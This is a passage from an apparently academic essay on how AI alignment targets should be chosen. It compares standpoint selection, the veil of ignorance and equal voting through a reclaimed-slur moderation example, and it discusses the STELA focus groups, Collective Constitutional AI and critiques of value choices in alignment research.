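A test would help, but Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that selecting decision-makers by observed competence often produces a biased group. A test on friendly uses of the slur, for instance, might mostly select people who enjoy using it. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, makes a similar objection to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education may improve judgment, but educated people may share biases of race, class or gender that cancel the improvement.

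Estlund writes about governments, which can force people to obey. A platform can't jail anyone, and users who dislike its filter can try another. His argument therefore matters most for AI systems that people can't easily avoid, such as those a government uses to deliver public services.

### Finding harms, weighing them and deciding

A developer choosing an alignment target has to find out what harms a system could cause, weigh those harms against other goods, and reach a decision that people have reason to accept. Each of the three positions is strongest at a different step.

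Starting from marginalized lives works best for finding harms because the usual problem is missing information, and the people a system fails are likely to have some of it. A veil of ignorance adds no information, and a vote mostly records what people already think.

The main danger in weighing harms is that people favor themselves. Gay users may give lost accounts too much weight if they like the word and too little if they hate it. The veil experiments suggest that people choose less selfishly when they don't know their own positions. Learning from people's existing choices wouldn't settle how to weigh harms because, as Gabriel points out, people could be mistaken about what they ought to do.

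The case for giving everyone an equal vote is strongest when someone has to make a final decision. The losers need a reason to accept the result that doesn't require them to think the winners are wiser, and having had the same say as everyone else is such a reason. A choice made behind a veil of ignorance can't give them that reason if they never took part. But a platform's users have an equal say only if they vote too, not just its hired raters.

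### What counts as a harm

A standpoint theorist could reply that these steps can't be separated, because calling something a harm already implies that it is bad. If a platform's list of harms includes "losing an account" but not "having to hide how you talk to your friends", whoever wrote the list has already made part of the decision.

Fazelpour and Fleisher describe the suppression of disagreement in AI development as a "coupled ethical-epistemic" concern, a term they take from the philosopher Nancy Tuana. In such cases, unnoticed value judgments built into a method affect both what researchers find out and who is harmed.

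The standpoint theorist is right that no list of harms is neutral, but this doesn't mean that the people who know most about the harms should control the list. If listing a harm is partly a value judgment, other people who must live under the rule have a claim to help make it. Some of the facts can also be separated from the judgment. A platform can report that 300 people lost accounts last month without settling whether it wronged them. The platform could let gay users draft the list, let other users challenge it, and reopen it once the rule has been in force for a while.

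### Rules from four communities

Google DeepMind tried a version of the standpoint approach in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight online focus groups it held, two for each of four communities. The 44 participants were 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians, and each received $150.

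Experts on abuse aimed at each community listed typical themes. The researchers had a language model generate conversations on these themes, then picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated six to nine conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes in groups of four to six with a professional moderator. Afterward they rated each conversation again, without seeing one another's ratings. They didn't have to reach a consensus.

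A general rule against insults would miss the kinds of harm that participants raised about two chatbot conversations. In one, someone from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first said they would probably be eligible, but when they mentioned five years of work as a software engineer, it told them they were no longer "underprivileged". A participant worried that an answer like this could discourage someone from pursuing a degree. In the other, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to their lack of access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct, but said it left out the worse services that states provide to Black schools.

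Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules. For example, a complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental toward the user. Experts then checked the rules against what participants had said. The researchers compared the final 38 rules with the published rules for three chatbots of the time: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how the rules in each set fall into some of the researchers' categories, with some rules counted in more than one.

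| Type of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't harm, harass or threaten people | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Be impartial | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Give useful information | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Admit uncertainty and don't presume | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Be factually correct | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Respect human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations, partly to protect the participants, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against blatant abuse. The developers were also writing rules for everything a chatbot might do, while the participants were reacting to a few conversations. The results therefore don't show that these communities care less than developers about harm or rights.

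Under the achievement thesis, the project also sampled social locations more than standpoints, because it chose people by demographic group and 90 minutes is a short time to develop a shared analysis. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants neither proposed rules nor controlled the materials. The researchers also had experts review the rules against legal and human rights standards, found some conflicts, and concluded that deferring to experts may sometimes be necessary. Knowledge of harm therefore didn't settle who should make the final decision, even in a project built on deference to communities.

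### Rules from a representative public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a cross-section of the public instead. Saffron Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*, and the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance it by race because the survey company didn't track race, and they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

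Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online tool called Polis, and could add statements of their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes in all. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was

(share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

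The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This rule is stricter than majority vote. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so a statement supported by everyone in A and 70% of B would have the support of about 89% of all participants, but its score of 0.70 would be too low for it to be kept.

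*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and that description is fair where small minorities are concerned. Suppose that 6% of each opinion group is gay and that a statement tells the AI to treat every slur as hate speech, whoever uses it. If 90% of the other participants agree but only 20% of the gay participants do, then 85.8% of each group agrees, and the statement passes with a score of 0.74. If the software had put the gay participants in a third group, the score would have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16.

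The researchers had started the voting with 21 statements of their own. One was that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and another was that it should protect free speech even when the content was offensive. Neither is among the final 75 principles. But the list does include a principle to choose the "least toxic" response and another to choose the response most accepting of people of different sexual orientations. The first could count against the greeting in our example and the second in its favor. The researchers left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

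They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Saffron Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the public had asked for responses that were accessible to disabled people, which Anthropic's constitution didn't mention. If so, an equal vote can sometimes help a marginalized group without giving its members extra weight.

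About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. One of the biggest differences was that the public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Bergman and colleagues found the same difference between their participants and Anthropic, and suggested that people who often go unheard might care especially about impartiality. But a sample of the general public also asked for it, so the simplest explanation is that ordinary users want impartial answers more than developers assumed, whether or not they are marginalized. Researchers would have to show the same conversations to focus groups from other parts of the population to find out what difference marginalization makes.

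### What came next

Some later projects give communities more control over what an evaluation covers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test for healthcare chatbots in which community members and medical experts create both the categories and the judgments. *CALMA* (2025) separates which values matter in a setting from what position a model should take on each. It notes that participants in Bergman and colleagues' study worked within themes chosen in advance. If the theme is hateful speech, participants may never mention that a filter has cut them off from their friends.

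Sampling remains difficult. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) combines a large representative survey with a new preference dataset, and documents obstacles to making the dataset representative.

It is also uncertain how much a public constitution changes a model's behavior. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle. Until they do, people who win a vote on a principle can't be sure that the result affects how the model behaves.

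In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think the problem is that values are written as loose text. They cite "The AI should be fun", a principle from a public process, as one that nobody could apply consistently, and they warn that political slogans can take over lists of such principles. The bad outcomes they attribute to this approach include AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

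Edelman and colleagues prefer methods that ask people what they would pay attention to in a particular case. In one study they describe, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants could name considerations such as kindness or support instead of choosing a side. For the greeting, someone might name "whether the friend would take it as affection", which is much more useful than "least toxic". But two people who care about kindness can disagree about what is kind to a bystander. Edelman and colleagues also admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

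### The researchers' own values

In these projects, researchers made many of the decisions. They chose the conversations, merged and reworded statements, and set the cutoff. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that alignment research in general depends heavily on values and handles them badly.

Words such as "aligned" and "harmless" mix fact with evaluation, so a finding that some method makes models less harmful assumes a view about what harm is. Researchers must also decide which errors are worse. Suppose two filters each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 messages. One wrongly deletes 40 harmless messages and misses 10 hostile ones, while the other wrongly deletes 10 and misses 40. Both are 95% accurate, but we can't say which is safer without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

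Dung mainly complains that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated and have no systematic way of choosing them. In one influential paper on preference training, researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and said this was enough for studying "technical alignment". They didn't present their main results as depending on that choice. Dung examined only a selection of papers and accepts that it would take a full review to confirm how common this is.

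The choice of values can be just as informal. *Desired behaviors* quotes researchers who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of "what we want". It calls this reasoning circular. Technical choices may also favor some values over others. Gabriel suggests that reinforcement learning, which maximizes a score, fits more easily with moral theories that maximize some good than with rights that limit what may be done to anyone.

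This is a strong case for applying Harding's standard to the researchers themselves. Dung recommends that researchers state their controversial assumptions, show how their results depend on them, and seek criticism from ethicists and from citizens' panels, which are representative groups that hear from experts before deliberating. Saffron Huang and colleagues already do some of this by listing the subjective decisions they made.

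Dung also wants people without strong commercial interests to have more power over the field, which disclosure alone wouldn't achieve. But Dung doesn't want the public to have complete control. Popular opinion can be wrong, and researchers may reasonably study risks that most people haven't thought about.

### One rule on reclaimed slurs

Suppose a platform can delete all reclaimed slurs, allow them all, or allow them only between people who have said they welcome the word. The table shows how each method would approach the choice. The third row is a prediction from the invented example, not a finding.

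| | Standpoint selection | Veil of ignorance | Equal counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | What happens to people who use, receive or hate the word, and what do current rules miss? | Which rule would you choose if you could turn out to be any of these people? | Which rule do users prefer? |
| Information it uses | Affected users' experiences and analysis, checked against the platform's logs | A description of each position and, on Harsanyi's version, how many people are in it | Every user's vote, however much or little they know |
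| Rule it tends to produce | Allow welcome uses and let users appeal deletions | Allow welcome uses, if losing an account is worse than having to mute a word | Delete them all, if most users know the word only as an insult |
| Who could reasonably object | Gay users who hate the word and whom nobody consulted; others who doubt the choice of experts | Anyone whose position the description gets wrong | Gay users who lose every vote like this one |

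Critics of standpoint selection may call it partisan. The platform has to decide which groups count as marginalized and who speaks for them, and people's answers often follow their politics. Elite capture makes the problem worse, since the advocates a platform can easily find may not share most gay users' views.

The platform can partly answer this by applying the same rule to everyone. It would consult whichever group a policy affects most, so evangelical Christians would help identify the harms of a policy on religious insults. It would use each group's testimony as evidence, without giving the group extra votes. This is less than some standpoint theorists want, but a user who disagrees with a group's politics could accept it. If the platform gave the group the final decision, that user could fairly ask Estlund's question.

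Critics of equal counting raise an objection that is at least as serious, saying that it entrenches existing power. If gay users are 6% of the electorate, they can win only by persuading many other people. Someone who happens to be in the minority on one vote will usually be in the majority on another, but gay users may lose on reclaimed slurs, then on drag humor, then on dating profiles, because the same misunderstanding decides each vote. Whoever runs the vote can also affect the result by choosing the options.

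A defender of equal counting can point out that every alternative lets someone overrule the majority, and that platforms have often used such power badly. That is a good reason to keep the vote, but the platform can hold it after people have learned what the rule does. A citizens' panel could first hear from the people affected and choose a rule behind a veil of ignorance, then put its proposal to all users.

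Users could also vote to let people who receive a reclaimed slur decide whether it was welcome, much as patients consent to treatment by doctors. Gay users would then have authority over the rule because other users had given it to them. If users refused, the platform could still exempt welcome uses by arguing that deleting them violates a right that no vote should override. It would have to defend that right to the people who had refused, using reasons they could accept without first agreeing that gay users know best.
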